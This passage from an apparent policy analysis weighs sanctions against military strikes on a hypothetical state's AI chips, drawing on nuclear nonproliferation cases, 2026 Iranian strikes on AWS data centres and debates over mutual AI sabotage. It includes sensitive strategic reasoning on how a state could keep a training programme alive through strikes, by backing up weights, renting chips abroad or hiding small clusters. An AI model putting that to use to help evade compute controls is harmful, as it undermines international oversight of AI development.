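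At the end of April, AWS announced that neither its Bahrain region nor its UAE region could support customers' applications and that repairs would take several months (Tanna, *Amazon says Bahrain, UAE cloud regions damaged in regional conflict*). Iran struck the Bahrain site again on 21 July (Goldman, *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*). In mid-September, AWS concluded that it could not recover data held only in one of the Emirati zones, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). AWS was still replacing equipment and gave no date for finishing. Some of the loss in Bahrain may have come from the attacks after March.

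Most customers recovered long before their data centres did. They restored backups or copied whatever data they could still reach, and resumed work in other AWS regions.

Analysts disagree about what Iran was trying to do. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that Iran wanted to impose costs on the Gulf states and American companies, find out whether the sites supported enemy forces, and disrupt daily life. Iran probably did not know whether American or Israeli forces used these buildings, so it could not have counted on any military effect. The Georgia Tech article suggests that the drones may simply have hit easy targets. Data centres are large and fragile and have no air defences of their own, and Iran had fired thousands of missiles and drones at the two countries.

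*Data Center Warfare*, an article from West Point's Modern War Institute, gives reasons to expect more such attacks: data centres cannot move, are expensive to build and depend on local power and water, and one hit harms every organisation that relies on the centre. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London, told Fortune that he expects the risk to grow if data centres become important for military information (*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, 2026).

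It is less clear that the attacks changed anyone's plans. Soliman (2026) argues in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* that Iran tried and failed to make the Emirates hesitate about building AI infrastructure. Goldman reports that the Gulf governments remain committed, but that insurance is becoming more expensive and some insurers are refusing to cover certain risks. That could still discourage foreign companies.

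The strikes are good evidence that a few drones can close a data centre for more than six months. They are weaker evidence that drones can stop an AI programme, because Iran attacked ordinary cloud services whose owner had spare capacity around the world. State N has only 5,000 chips and might have nowhere to move its work, so a similar attack could hurt it more.

### What a strike leaves behind

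A strike on a data centre cannot destroy a model if its owner has kept a copy elsewhere. The weights of DeepSeek-V3 take up about 700 gigabytes, which fit on one ordinary hard drive. The model can run on 16 H100s, few enough that the MIRI draft would not require them to be registered. State N could therefore still use a model that it had finished training before the strike.

Even an unfinished training run can survive the loss of its data center if a recent copy of the model is stored elsewhere. Suppose members destroy State N's building 150 days into a 180-day run on all 5,000 chips. With such a copy, State N needs another 150,000 chip-days to finish, which would take a month on 5,000 rented chips or five months on 1,000 of its own. If the only copy was in the building, it has to start again, and 1,000 chips would need about two and a half years. Similarly, AWS's customers recovered if they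 had copies elsewhere, but not if their data was in a single zone.

The staff would also survive if they were elsewhere during the strike, and neither MAIM's ladder nor Article XII lists scientists as targets. The survivors would remember which experiments had worked, so a second attempt should take them less effort. Algorithms would keep improving while State N rebuilt. At a threefold gain each year, the 5,000 chips it bought over the next five months could do as much as 7,900 could have done on the day of the strike.

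If State N rents chips in another country, members could destroy them only by attacking a state that may have no part in the dispute and a data center that other customers also use. It would be far easier to persuade the provider to close State N's account.

Finally, members would have to find nearly all of State N's own chips. A strike that destroyed 95% of them would leave 250, enough to reach the MIRI draft's ceiling within 180 days. Those chips would fit in a building too small for satellites to pick out.

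## What happened when governments tried both against nuclear programmes?

Governments have used force and diplomacy against nuclear programmes since the 1940s, and they used both against Iraq and Iran. Researchers have looked for patterns across these cases, but the patterns are easy to misread because governments do not choose at random whom to sanction or bomb.

### Sanctions work best as a threat

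*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) argues that the successes of sanctions are hard to see because a government that expects punishment and has a lot to lose never starts a nuclear programme. The visible record seems poor, since the United States sanctioned Pakistan and North Korea and both built nuclear weapons.

Miller, a political scientist, ran a statistical analysis on a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, compiled a data set of American nonproliferation sanctions, and studied the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes in detail. In his account, new American laws made the threat of sanctions credible in the late 1970s. After that, sanctions failed to stop programmes that were already under way, but the threat deterred other states from starting, especially those that relied on the United States for trade and security. Only isolated regimes, which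 had the least to lose from sanctions, still pursued the bomb.

Suppose 20 governments want a nuclear weapon, and 17 of them depend heavily on American trade or protection. The threat of American sanctions deters those 17 from starting a programme. The other three go ahead, the United States sanctions them, and none gives in. A researcher who counted only imposed sanctions would find no successes in three attempts, although the policy had prevented 17 of 20 programmes.

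The historical numbers fit this story. Nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since, according to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*. But the decline could also be partly due to the NPT, which came into force in 1970, and to the main nuclear exporters' agreement a few years later to restrict their sales. Dependence on the United States might also make a government less interested in a bomb, because a country with American troops on its soil already has a protector. However, South Korea and Taiwan both started programmes despite American protection, before the threat of sanctions was credible, which supports Miller's case.

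Miller's doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, finds that the threat of sanctions can sometimes stop a programme that has already begun, if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the chance of sanctions. His cases are Taiwan and Pakistan. Any halt in Pakistan was temporary, since the country tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

This suggests that members of a compute treaty should agree on penalties and announce them before anyone starts to build. State N already has 5,000 chips, so threats may have less effect on it, unless it depends on members and did not expect them to act. The same penalties could still deter the next country.

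### How much delay a strike buys

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) studied when countries attack each other's nuclear facilities, using every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a country did so or seriously considered it. Attacks were more likely if the two countries had fought before and if the target was highly authoritarian. Fox and colleagues reran part of the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code, and got the same estimate for past fighting, 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006. The effect is clearly above zero, but its size is very uncertain.

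Fuhrmann and Kreps also found little sign that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers. Some cases in Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* suggest otherwise. India dropped its plans to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s partly because officials feared condemnation. The United States held back from bombing China in the early 1960s, and North Korea in 1994, partly because of the likely military consequences. Both findings could be right if such fears restrain most governments but not those that feel most threatened.

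The same two scholars later studied 16 attacks made between 1942 and 2007 to see whether they worked. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime attacks did worse, because they often missed or the attackers did not know where the important sites were.

The Allied campaign against Germany's supply of heavy water, which German scientists needed for a reactor, shows how much persistence interdiction can take. British commandos tried to destroy the Norsk Hydro plant in occupied Norway in 1942 and failed. A bombing raid in November 1943 set production back by a few months. When the Germans tried to ship the heavy water and equipment home in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying them.

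Attackers choose their targets, which biases these results in two directions. They prefer targets they can destroy. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each had one crucial facility, so those raids probably make strikes look more effective than they would be against a larger programme. But attackers also target the governments they fear most, which may be the most determined to rebuild, making strikes look less effective. With only 16 cases, it is hard to say which bias is larger.

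The strikes that delayed programmes came well before the target was close to having a bomb. A strike may therefore achieve much less if a government waits for better evidence.

### Six programmes before Iran's

The table includes Iran for comparison.

| Programme | Containment | Interdiction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | American threats to withdraw support | None | Stopped in the 1970s |
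| Taiwan | American pressure, twice | None | Stopped in the 1970s and again in 1988 |
| Iraq | Sanctions and inspections from 1991 | Strikes in 1981, 1991, 1993 and 1998 | Ended in 1991 |
| Syria | Very little | One strike, in 2007 | Never rebuilt |
| Libya | Sanctions, then a bargain | None, apart from a cargo the shipowner agreed to divert | Given up in 2003 |
| North Korea | Sanctions, talks and an eight-year freeze | None carried out | First nuclear test in 2006 |
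| Iran | Sanctions, then the 2015 deal | Stuxnet, and strikes in 2025 and 2026 | No known bomb, but enriched uranium unaccounted for |

South Korea began working towards a bomb in the early 1970s, when it feared that American troops would leave. It arranged to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. American officials warned that the purchase would endanger South Korea's whole relationship with the United States, including American help with its civilian reactors, and South Korea cancelled the order in 1976. Taiwan gave up similar work under American pressure in the late 1970s but later resumed it in secret. The United States found out from an informant at Taiwan's nuclear research institute, who fled the country in January 1988. Taiwan then shut down the reactor that could have supplied the plutonium.

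Both countries relied on the United States for their defence, so losing its support would have hurt them far more than a trade embargo. Members could make the same threat to State N only if one of them protected it. Taiwan's second attempt shows that a government may need to keep monitoring another state after its pressure has worked.

Iraq is the most disputed case. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister, said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs. France never rebuilt the reactor, so the raid ended any chance of Iraq using it to make a bomb.

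Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist, argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid also set off a secret weapons programme. In her account, Iraq had been drifting towards a nuclear option without a firm plan. After the raid, Saddam Hussein committed himself to enriching uranium, and the staff grew from a few hundred to several thousand. International inspectors and French technicians could watch Osirak, but they could not see the new work. Enrichment was also a slower and harder route, and Iraq still had no bomb ten years later.

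The disagreement is largely about whether Iraq could have taken plutonium from Osirak without being caught. If so, Israel gained several years, but if inspectors and the French would have prevented it, Israel removed a small danger and helped to create a larger one.

Iraq's secret programme ended only after the Gulf War. Bombing had damaged some of it, but inspectors with sweeping powers found and dismantled much of the rest, while sanctions made it hard to buy replacements. In January 1993 the United States fired cruise missiles at the Zaafaraniyah enrichment plant to punish Iraq for obstructing the inspectors. Fuhrmann writes that the strike significantly curtailed one of Iraq's enrichment methods, although American investigators later dated the end of the weapons programme to 1991. Together, force and containment achieved more in Iraq than the 1981 raid had alone, but the inspectors had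 such wide access only because Iraq had lost a war.

Syria offers the strongest evidence that a single strike can work. In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor at al Kibar that Syria was building with North Korean help and had not yet switched on. Syria bulldozed the ruins and never replaced the reactor. Its whole programme seems to have relied on one building and a foreign partner, and it could not rebuild openly because it denied that the reactor had existed. It was also in a civil war less than four years later. These conditions probably made the effect of the strike last longer than it would have elsewhere.

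Libya agreed in December 2003, two months after the BBC China seizure, to give up its programme in return for sanctions relief and informal security assurances. It gave up little, because it had only got a handful of centrifuges running. In 2011 the United States backed a NATO air campaign that helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, who had made the deal.

North Korea was a harder target for both courses. In 1994, after inspectors found irregularities at its nuclear sites, William Perry, the American defence secretary, and others were ready to risk a war over the nuclear programme. Negotiators instead reached the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil, two power reactors and an easing of sanctions. The freeze lasted eight years, during which the United States repeatedly delayed the promised benefits and North Korea started a secret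 enrichment programme. The deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Petrovics (2021), in *The Right Tool*, notes that the country has withstood decades of sanctions and negotiations.

It is hard to say whether a strike in 1994 would have done better. The important plants were close together at Yongbyon, but the CIA thought North Korea might already have separated enough plutonium for one or two bombs. A strike could have destroyed the plants but missed that plutonium.

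In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), Miller argues that sanctions deter a state only if it believes it can avoid them by holding back. The United States has weakened that belief through its treatment of earlier targets. It kept severe sanctions on Iraq after Iraq had dismantled its weapons programmes, and then invaded. It delayed the benefits it had promised North Korea, and it helped overthrow Libya's leader after he had disarmed. In the inequality used earlier for China, (p − q)T > C, each episode raises q, the chance that a state suffers even if it complies. Miller recommends faster and more meaningful sanctions relief, and closer consultation with Congress so that a new president is less likely to abandon a deal.

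Inducements and cooperation between rivals have also had successes. Bell et al. (2023) credit American policy with persuading Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to give up the nuclear weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union. They also credit the United States with working alongside the Soviet Union to build the nonproliferation regime. That cooperation is some encouragement for a compute treaty led by the United States and China. But Russia later invaded Ukraine despite having given it security assurances, which may make other states reluctant to trade weapons for promises.

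### Iran, from sanctions to war

In 2006 the UN Security Council demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium, and imposed several rounds of sanctions over the next four years. Iran kept adding centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that separate the isotope needed for a bomb. It had a few hundred in 2006 and about 19,000 by 2013.

Stuxnet, a computer worm that researchers discovered in 2010, attacked the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. Reporters and security researchers widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted responsibility. The worm took over the industrial controllers that set the centrifuges' speed. It made the machines spin too fast or too slowly until they failed, while the operators' screens showed normal readings.

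Iran removed about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 installed centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010, and many analysts blame the Stuxnet worm for most of those losses. But Iran soon replaced them, and Natanz produced more enriched uranium in 2010 than in 2009. The attackers avoided a war and may have delayed Iran's expansion by some months. Stuxnet is probably the closest precedent for covertly sabotaging a data centre, and it suggests that a state with spare parts can recover quickly.

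Diplomacy made more progress after 2012, when the United States and Europe cut Iran's oil exports roughly in half. Under the 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran agreed to reduce its installed centrifuges to about 6,000 and its enriched uranium to about 203 kg, at no more than 3.67% enrichment, and to accept much closer inspection. American officials estimated that the deal lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

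Critics objected that the main limits would expire after 10 to 15 years. But President Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, although Iran was still complying. Iran began exceeding the limits the following year. In February 2021 it stopped allowing the extra inspections it had accepted, and two months later it started enriching to 60%, far above what a power station needs.

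By 13 June 2025, when Israel began bombing, Iran had 9,875 kg of enriched uranium, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). That was nearly 50 times the deal's limit. The stock included 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, and inspectors had directly verified all but 8 kg of that 60% material.

Israel attacked for 12 days, and American aircraft struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. Israel also killed at least a dozen nuclear scientists. President Trump said the strikes had obliterated the programme, but Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) reported an early American intelligence assessment that they had delayed it by only a few months.

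Later estimates were higher. According to JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (2026), American analysts thought before the strikes that Iran could build a bomb in three to six months, and afterwards that it would need nine to twelve. On those figures, the strikes added three to nine months. Both estimates count from a decision by Iran to build a bomb, so they do not predict when it will have one.

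The surviving uranium is the main reason the delay was not longer. Making a kilogram of 90% uranium, the usual grade for weapons, takes about 193 separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment effort) if the plant starts with natural uranium and discards the waste at 0.3%. Starting from 60% takes only about two. Iran had therefore already done about 99% of the work on its 60% uranium. A group of 174 of its better centrifuges, each doing about five units a year, could finish the material for one bomb in roughly three weeks. Turning that material into a working weapon would take longer. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites experts who think the 60% uranium could be enough for up to ten bombs after further processing.

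Iran may also have somewhere to do that processing. On 12 June 2025 it declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. IAEA inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel's attack began that morning. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel complex where the agency thinks Iran keeps a significant amount of its most highly enriched uranium. Satellite images had shown regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to those tunnels in February.

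Inspectors have lost most of their access since the strikes. The IAEA withdrew its staff in June 2025 for their safety, and in early July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September the two sides agreed on how inspections would resume. Iran cancelled that agreement on 20 November, the day the agency's board passed a resolution demanding information about Iran's uranium stock. The agency says it can no longer give the stock's size, composition or location.

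The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after a round of indirect talks in Geneva that the IAEA's head attended. The campaign concentrated on conventional military targets, although satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy water plant at Khondab. Two months into the war, American intelligence agencies had not changed their estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb, according to Reuters' *War fails to cripple Iran's nuclear capability* (2026).

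That estimate suggests that the new attacks did little further damage to the nuclear programme. The estimated time also had not shortened in the ten months since the first strikes, so Iran had probably not rebuilt much. The second reading is more favourable to the strikes, but neither is very certain without inspectors.

Bombing has not so far produced a lasting settlement. In June 2026, the head of the IAEA said a deal gave his inspectors access, but Iran's deputy foreign minister said no such access was planned (Reuters, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, 2026). By July, American analysts thought continuing strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position (Asharq Al-Awsat, *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position*, 2026).

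In November, talks were deadlocked, and the only site that inspectors had visited in the previous quarter was the undamaged power station at Bushehr. The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* reports that Western governments accused Iran of stonewalling, and that Iran replied it had no guarantee that the United States would not use inspectors' findings to choose new targets. Iran has other reasons to hide its uranium, but this objection would be hard to answer even if Iran were acting in good faith. State N could make the same objection if members asked for a list of its data centres while reserving the right to bomb them.

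The deal and the strikes added roughly similar amounts of time, although the comparison is rough because the estimates measure different things. The deal added about nine or ten months to the time Iran needed to make the uranium for a bomb, while the strikes added three to nine months to the time it needed to build one. The two differed more clearly in what outsiders could see. Under the deal, inspectors could tell whether Iran was keeping to its limits. Since the strikes, governments have had to estimate the location of several hundred kilograms of near-weapons-grade uranium from satellite images and intelligence. But the deal gave this advantage only while both governments kept to it, and one of them withdrew after less than three years.

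### How chips differ from uranium

Nuclear material can leave traces long after a state removes it. IAEA inspectors found uranium particles at al Kibar after Syria had cleared the site. Chips leave no such trace, so inspectors who arrived at an empty data hall could not tell whether it had been used to train a model or host a bank's website.

Chips are bulkier than enriched uranium, however, and they need power whenever they run. Iran's entire stock of 60% uranium weighs less than half a tonne, not counting its containers. State N's 5,000 chips fill 625 servers, which weigh about 81 tonnes and draw 5 megawatts. State N would find it much harder than Iran to move everything into a tunnel before an attack. But it could reach the MIRI draft's ceiling in 180 days with only 163 chips, in 21 servers that weigh under three tonnes and would fit on a single lorry.

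Civilian use also makes chips a harder case. Ordinary power stations use uranium enriched to about 5% or less, so a stockpile of hundreds of kilograms at 60% is hard to justify as civilian. AI chips have ordinary civilian uses, so owning them is much weaker evidence of intent. Even in nuclear cases, attackers have not always spared civilian sites. Osirak was officially a civilian reactor under international inspection, and Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr during the Iran–Iraq War.

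A state could replace chips much faster than enrichment plants. There is no public evidence that Iran had replaced its three damaged enrichment plants 17 months after the June 2025 strikes. At its present rate, State N would buy 17,000 chips in that time, more than three times what it has now. Embargoes therefore matter more after a strike on chips than after a strike on centrifuges.

They should also be more effective. Pakistan, Iran and North Korea all learned to build centrifuges, with help from A. Q. Khan's smuggling network or from designs he had stolen. Advanced AI chips are much harder to make without foreign help. Even Taiwan, which makes most of them, needs Dutch machines to print the circuits. In this respect State N is more like Syria in 2007, or Iraq before the Osirak raid, than like Iran. France's decision not to rebuild the reactor did much to make the effect of the Osirak raid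 last. But if State N's suppliers will already refuse to sell, a strike adds less, because it destroys only the chips State N already has, which will eventually break anyway.

China today is more like Iran, because its own factories can replace some of what it loses, but China in the early 1960s may be a better comparison. President Kennedy seriously considered attacking China's nuclear programme, even with tactical nuclear weapons, but the United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

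The nuclear equivalent of a chip is probably a centrifuge, since both are machines for making something else. Iran's surviving enriched uranium then corresponds to a trained model, the product of work that the attackers were too late to stop. But a state can copy a model's weights to another country in an afternoon, while uranium takes up space and a state that loses it has to enrich more.

A freeze on chips would also become less effective as algorithms improved. The amount of uranium needed for a simple bomb has changed little in decades, so a freeze on enriched uranium can also limit the number of bombs a state could make. North Korea's plutonium freeze lasted eight years. If members froze State N at 5,000 chips for that long and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the same chips could do more than 6,000 times as much work by the end. Even at 1.5-fold a year, they could do 25 times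 as much.

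## How could either course lead to a wider conflict?

Iraq and Syria did not retaliate after Israel destroyed their reactors, but Iran did when Israel attacked it in June 2025. It fired missiles at Israel and, after American aircraft joined the attack, at an American air base in Qatar. Iran warned of the attack on the base beforehand, nobody died there, and a ceasefire followed within a day. Eight months later the same countries were fighting a much larger war, in which Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. An attack on a state's AI chips could lead to any of these outcomes, depending largely on how the target can retaliate and what it thinks the attacker wants.

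### How a limited strike could spread

State N's most direct reply to losing a data centre would be to attack one of the attacker's. At Epoch AI's prices, State N's 5,000 chips and the building around them are worth about $250 million, while one large American site costs $35 billion, or 140 times as much. State N could not easily reach a site in Tennessee, but American companies also build abroad. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* suggests that adversaries who want to hurt a rival may become more interested in data centres. Members would have far more to lose than State N if the two sides attacked each other's data centres, though they could also recover more easily.

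State N could instead retaliate in an area unrelated to AI. It might close its ports to members' ships, support a militia that attacks their troops, or hack their hospitals. Such responses are hard to keep proportionate. State N's leaders might think a week of disrupted hospitals was a modest answer to losing their whole AI programme, while members whose patients had died would see it as a new and worse attack.

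A strike may also look like the start of a larger attack. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have shared a Pentagon cloud contract since 2022, and Chinese policy encourages companies to put civilian technology to military use. American missiles aimed at an AI data centre in China might therefore also knock out systems that process radar data or carry military messages. Chinese commanders would have to decide quickly whether this was a limited attack on AI or the first step in an attack on their nuclear forces. James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar, described a similar danger for satellites and communications networks in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018).

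Separating military from civilian computing would reduce that danger. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose that leading states and companies make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example by running it on distinct hardware (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*). But they note that the two often work in exactly the same way, so a government could cheat easily.

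Finally, the target may hurry or hide its programme, as Iraq did after the Osirak raid. A finished model survives a strike if a copy exists elsewhere, so a state that expects an attack has a reason to start training immediately with whatever chips it has. It may also skip safety tests to save time, a bad result for members whose main fear was that somebody would lose control of a model. If the state hides its chips, members will have worse information and more sites to hit, and each further round of strikes will look more like a war on the country as a whole.

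| Route to a wider conflict | Small importer without nuclear weapons (State N) | Nuclear-armed chip maker (China) | Former member with 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the attacker's data centres | Mostly sites in its own region, or cyberattacks | Sites anywhere, including the American mainland | Depends on its forces, but it may know where members have declared their chips |
| Reply in another field | Ports, militias, hacking | Minerals, trade, pressure on Taiwan | Members' companies and staff on its territory |
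| Misread strike | It may expect an invasion and call on a nuclear-armed ally | It may expect an attack on its nuclear forces | It may think members want to replace its government |
| Hurrying or hiding | Mostly hiding, since 163 chips fit on a lorry | Both, since it can also make more chips | Mostly hurrying, since it could finish a 5×10^26 FLOP run in under five months |

If the attacker keeps quiet, the target can hold back more easily. Israel did not officially admit to its 2007 raid for more than ten years, partly so that Syria's president would not feel obliged to respond. The MIRI draft requires a member that uses force to publish its reasons. This may reassure other governments, but it would prevent the target's leaders from pretending that nothing had happened.

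China would be unlikely to use a nuclear weapon over the loss of one data centre. But it could rebuild with its own chips, so the United States would have to keep attacking to hold the programme back, and each attack would give Chinese leaders more reason to fear for their nuclear forces. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even AGI would not give a country a reliable way to destroy or block a rival's nuclear weapons. If he is right, a nuclear power that falls behind in AI can still deter an invasion, and has less reason to strike first than many people assume. Karl Mueller, of the research organisation RAND, cautions that leaders will act on what they believe about AGI, whether or not it is true.

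### Can containment lead to war?

An embargo can also come before a war. By the summer of 1941 Japan had been fighting in China for four years, and it bought about 80% of its oil from the United States. In late July, as Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets. Japan then needed American permission to spend its money on oil, and officials never gave it. Britain and the Dutch East Indies cut off supplies too. Japan's reserves would last about two years, or less in a major war. On 7 December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor to keep the American fleet from interfering while it seized the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

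Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt intended a full oil embargo and how far the embargo caused the war. Jonathan Utley argued that the president meant to let some oil through, and that officials led by Dean Acheson at the State Department turned the freeze into a full embargo. Waldo Heinrichs thought Roosevelt chose a hard line deliberately, partly to keep Japan from attacking the Soviet Union. Scott Sagan argued that Japan's leaders went to war, after a long debate, because giving up their conquests seemed intolerable and their oil was running out. But they had already decided on 2 July, three weeks before the freeze, to push south even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. The embargo probably affected when Japan attacked more than whether it would clash with the United States.

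A chip embargo would usually put less time pressure on its target than the oil embargo put on Japan, because chips can work for years, whereas Japan used up its oil by running its ships. If 10% of State N's chips failed each year, it would still have half of them after six and a half years. At 30% a year, it would lose half in just under two years, which is closer to Japan's position.

State N also has no equivalent of the Dutch East Indies to seize. China might have one in Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Captured factories would soon stop without foreign tools and parts, so the chips alone would be a poor reason to invade. But if China already could not buy from those factories, it would lose less in a war that destroyed them.

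So far China has answered American controls with economic measures. On 3 December 2024, the day after the United States added 140 companies to its Entity List, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. China produces nearly all the world's gallium, which is used in some chips and radar. In April 2025, in response to new American tariffs, it began to require export licences for seven rare earth metals. Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week in May because it ran short of rare earth magnets.

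The largest confrontation came that autumn. In late September the United States extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. On 9 October China announced controls on more rare earths, and on foreign products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. It also said it would review exports case by case if they were for advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. President Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. Three weeks later he met President Xi in South Korea, and each government suspended its newest controls for a year.

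This is a fairly encouraging precedent for keeping a dispute over containment peaceful, since both governments de-escalated within a month. It is less encouraging for containment itself, because China's retaliation got the United States to suspend one of its own rules. China used the same method again in January 2026, when it banned exports of dual-use goods to military users in Japan after Japan's prime minister had suggested that an attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival. A government could also retaliate by restricting gas turbines, older chips or telecoms equipment, all of which Goujon and colleagues count as parts of the AI supply chain.

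State N is a small importer with less to withhold, so containment is more likely to turn violent when members try to enforce it. If resellers keep delivering 1,000 chips a month, members may begin to stop ships bound for State N, and if a captain refuses to stop, they will have to fire or back down.

### Would organised threats be safer?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that governments will threaten to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project whether or not anyone recommends it. Spies and military hackers already prepare to disrupt rivals' technology when much less is at stake. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models. Governments should therefore use MAIM's escalation ladder to make their threats orderly, telling one another what would provoke sabotage and escalating in steps that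 the other side can recognise.

The prediction seems right about spying and hacking, but the record on physical attacks is mixed. The United States held back from bombing China's nuclear programme in the 1960s and North Korea's in 1994, although it feared both. These cases are hard to reconcile with Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and do not cooperate.

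In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence, which depends on an unmistakable event, a missile launch. AI development has no such event, because a country can advance in small steps, none large enough to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at fully automated AI research, when large numbers of AI systems design their successors without human help. That line is clearer than "AGI", but a foreign government could not easily tell when a laboratory had crossed it.

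A compute treaty would set more exact thresholds, such as the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in MIRI's draft. But State N never agreed to them, and it passed the threshold for registering chips long ago. If treaty members had done nothing about its first 5,000 chips, it might reasonably doubt that they would bomb it over the next 1,000.

The threat is also less persuasive if the attack might fail. Hackers may not get in, and a developer can rebuild its data centre or move training elsewhere. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, add that giving up a programme costs a state about as much as losing it to sabotage, so it may as well try. Suppose that finishing the programme is worth V to the state, the work costs D, and rivals stop it with probability s. Trying is worthwhile if

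(1 − s)V > D.

If success is worth ten times what a state loses on each attempt, rivals have to stop more than 90% of attempts before the state is better off not trying. They can lower that percentage only by doing further damage, which also makes war more likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined rival, because the rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres and might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. But protection also makes sabotage less likely to succeed. In the example above, suppose the state doubles its spending to 2D and so reduces the chance of being stopped from 90% to 70%. Its expected return before costs rises from D to 3D, so an attempt that would only have broken even now has an expected net gain of D.

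Leaders may not believe a threat of sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and so never carry out the sabotage that MAIM depends on. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same policy to show that vague threats can work, because nobody has taken down the American power grid to find out where the limit is. The policy does support their point about vagueness, but if fear of a nuclear reply protects the power grid from hackers, it should also protect American data centres, and deterrence would no longer be mutual.

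Hendrycks and Khoja also say that sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who did it. Anonymous sabotage may deter the developer from continuing, but the victim could also blame the wrong country and start a war with it.

Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage coercive, while Hendrycks and Khoja regard sabotage as self-defence and call the pursuit of total dominance through superintelligence coercive. The self-defence argument is stronger against a superpower seeking dominance than against State N, which is building a programme far smaller than those that members ran before the treaty.

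Formal models do not settle the matter, because their results depend heavily on what the modeller assumes each side could lose. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) concludes that restraint is the rational choice for both countries. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of games, in which cooperation becomes possible when Root adds dangers that build up for everyone, such as misuse or a loss of control.

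Other critics would rather make sabotage and surprise less damaging. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. This would give American leaders less reason to panic over a Chinese breakthrough. The strategy is less suited to a compute treaty, because members who can tolerate an outsider's progress have less reason to accept limits on their own progress.

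On balance, the critics have the better argument about physical attacks on a nuclear power, which are too dangerous to threaten convincingly. Hendrycks and Khoja are more persuasive about espionage and minor sabotage, which will probably happen anyway. It would help if each government knew roughly how the other would interpret such acts.

### September 2026: the reaction to talk of strikes on China

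In late August, Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS, 2026) recommended that American officials rehearse when and how they might intervene to stop China from building AGI. The options for them to consider included military strikes on Chinese data centres. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group in Washington, said such strikes would risk a war between two nuclear powers. He thought it extremely reckless to bomb data centres over their possible future use.

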